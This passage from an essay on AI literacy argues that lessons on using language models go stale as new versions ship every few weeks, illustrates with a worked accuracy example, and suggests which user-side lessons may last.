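Users could share the work of learning to use language models. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, developers gave no guidance on the best way to use these systems, and people seemed to learn most from trial and error and from sharing experiences online. But users who have misjudged what a model can do may spread their misjudgements.

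### How soon a lesson goes out of date

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language models' general ability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

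This overstates how often any one user's system changes. Epoch AI counts every rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is small enough to be noise, and the new leader often comes from another company. A hospital that has approved one model won't replace it each time a competitor scores a point higher.

The release dates in the same data also show the time between one developer's versions, which is a more relevant measure. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and four more versions (GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5) by April 23, 2026, or about one every nine weeks. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 in 185 days, also about nine weeks per version.

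If an author needs six weeks to write a lesson and the model changes after nine, learners can use the lesson for only three weeks before someone has to recheck it. The work would be much easier to justify if the author kept the test cases and could rerun them on the new version in a week.

Research takes even longer than writing a tutorial. The consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, and *Organization Science* published the article in March 2026, two years after GPT-4 stopped being the leading model. GPT-4 couldn't solve the brand problem, but a current model might, so tutorial authors shouldn't reuse it as an example of failure. The finding about training may still hold, because it concerns how people respond to a lesson.

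An outdated lesson can make people worse off than no lesson. Suppose a firm uses a model for 100 questions, 20 of them about conflicts between figures and interviews. The old version gets 5 of these 20 right and 75 of the other 80. A lesson teaches consultants to answer the 20 themselves, and they get 18 right. The new version gets 19 of the 20 right but only 71 of the other 80. Consultants who still follow the lesson would then get 89 of the 100 questions right, compared with 90 if they used the model for all of them.

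| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 90 |
| Consultant who accepts every answer | 80 | 90 |
| Consultant who follows the old lesson | 93 | 89 |

The model has improved by ten points, but the trained consultant has become four points worse. The lesson used to add 13 right answers. Now it results in one fewer, and the consultant also spends time answering 20 questions by hand. The consultant would have no obvious way to notice this, because someone who stops using the model for a kind of question no longer sees how well it answers them.

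### What might outlast a version

Some mistakes persist through updates, so some rules may last for years. An author could find out which ones by running the same practice questions on each new version. If a share *s* of the rules survives each update, *s*ⁿ will still be valid after *n* updates. With an update every nine weeks, or about six a year, about 74 per cent of the rules would still hold after a year if 95 per cent survived each update, and about 26 per cent if 80 per cent did.

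None of the trials described here tracked a model's failures from one version to the next, so they can't be used to estimate *s*. They do suggest some lessons that might last. One is that a model can give fluent, convincing arguments for a wrong answer. This made mistakes hard to catch in the consultant experiment, and models that write better could make them even harder to catch. A lesson on this could show learners persuasive arguments for wrong answers and have them find the faulty claim. The lesson's author would need to replace examples that new versions get right, but learners would still practise the same skill.

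Users' mistakes may outlast the model's own, because an update won't necessarily stop people from expecting a model that is good at hard tasks to be good at easy ones. Vafa and colleagues found that greater ability didn't by itself remove this problem and could make it worse when mistakes had serious consequences. Linja's mental model matrix already has a box for how users get confused, and that box may need the fewest revisions for a language model.

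Some procedures don't depend on the model's version either. A consultant can choose a brand before reading the model's choice, then look for the reason if the two differ. Most consultants could solve the brand problem alone, so this procedure would have suited it, although they took seven minutes longer without GPT-4 than with it. The procedure makes less sense for work the model does better than its user, such as the creative tasks. Instructors would still have to teach which tasks need the extra time, and that part of the lesson goes out of date as models change.
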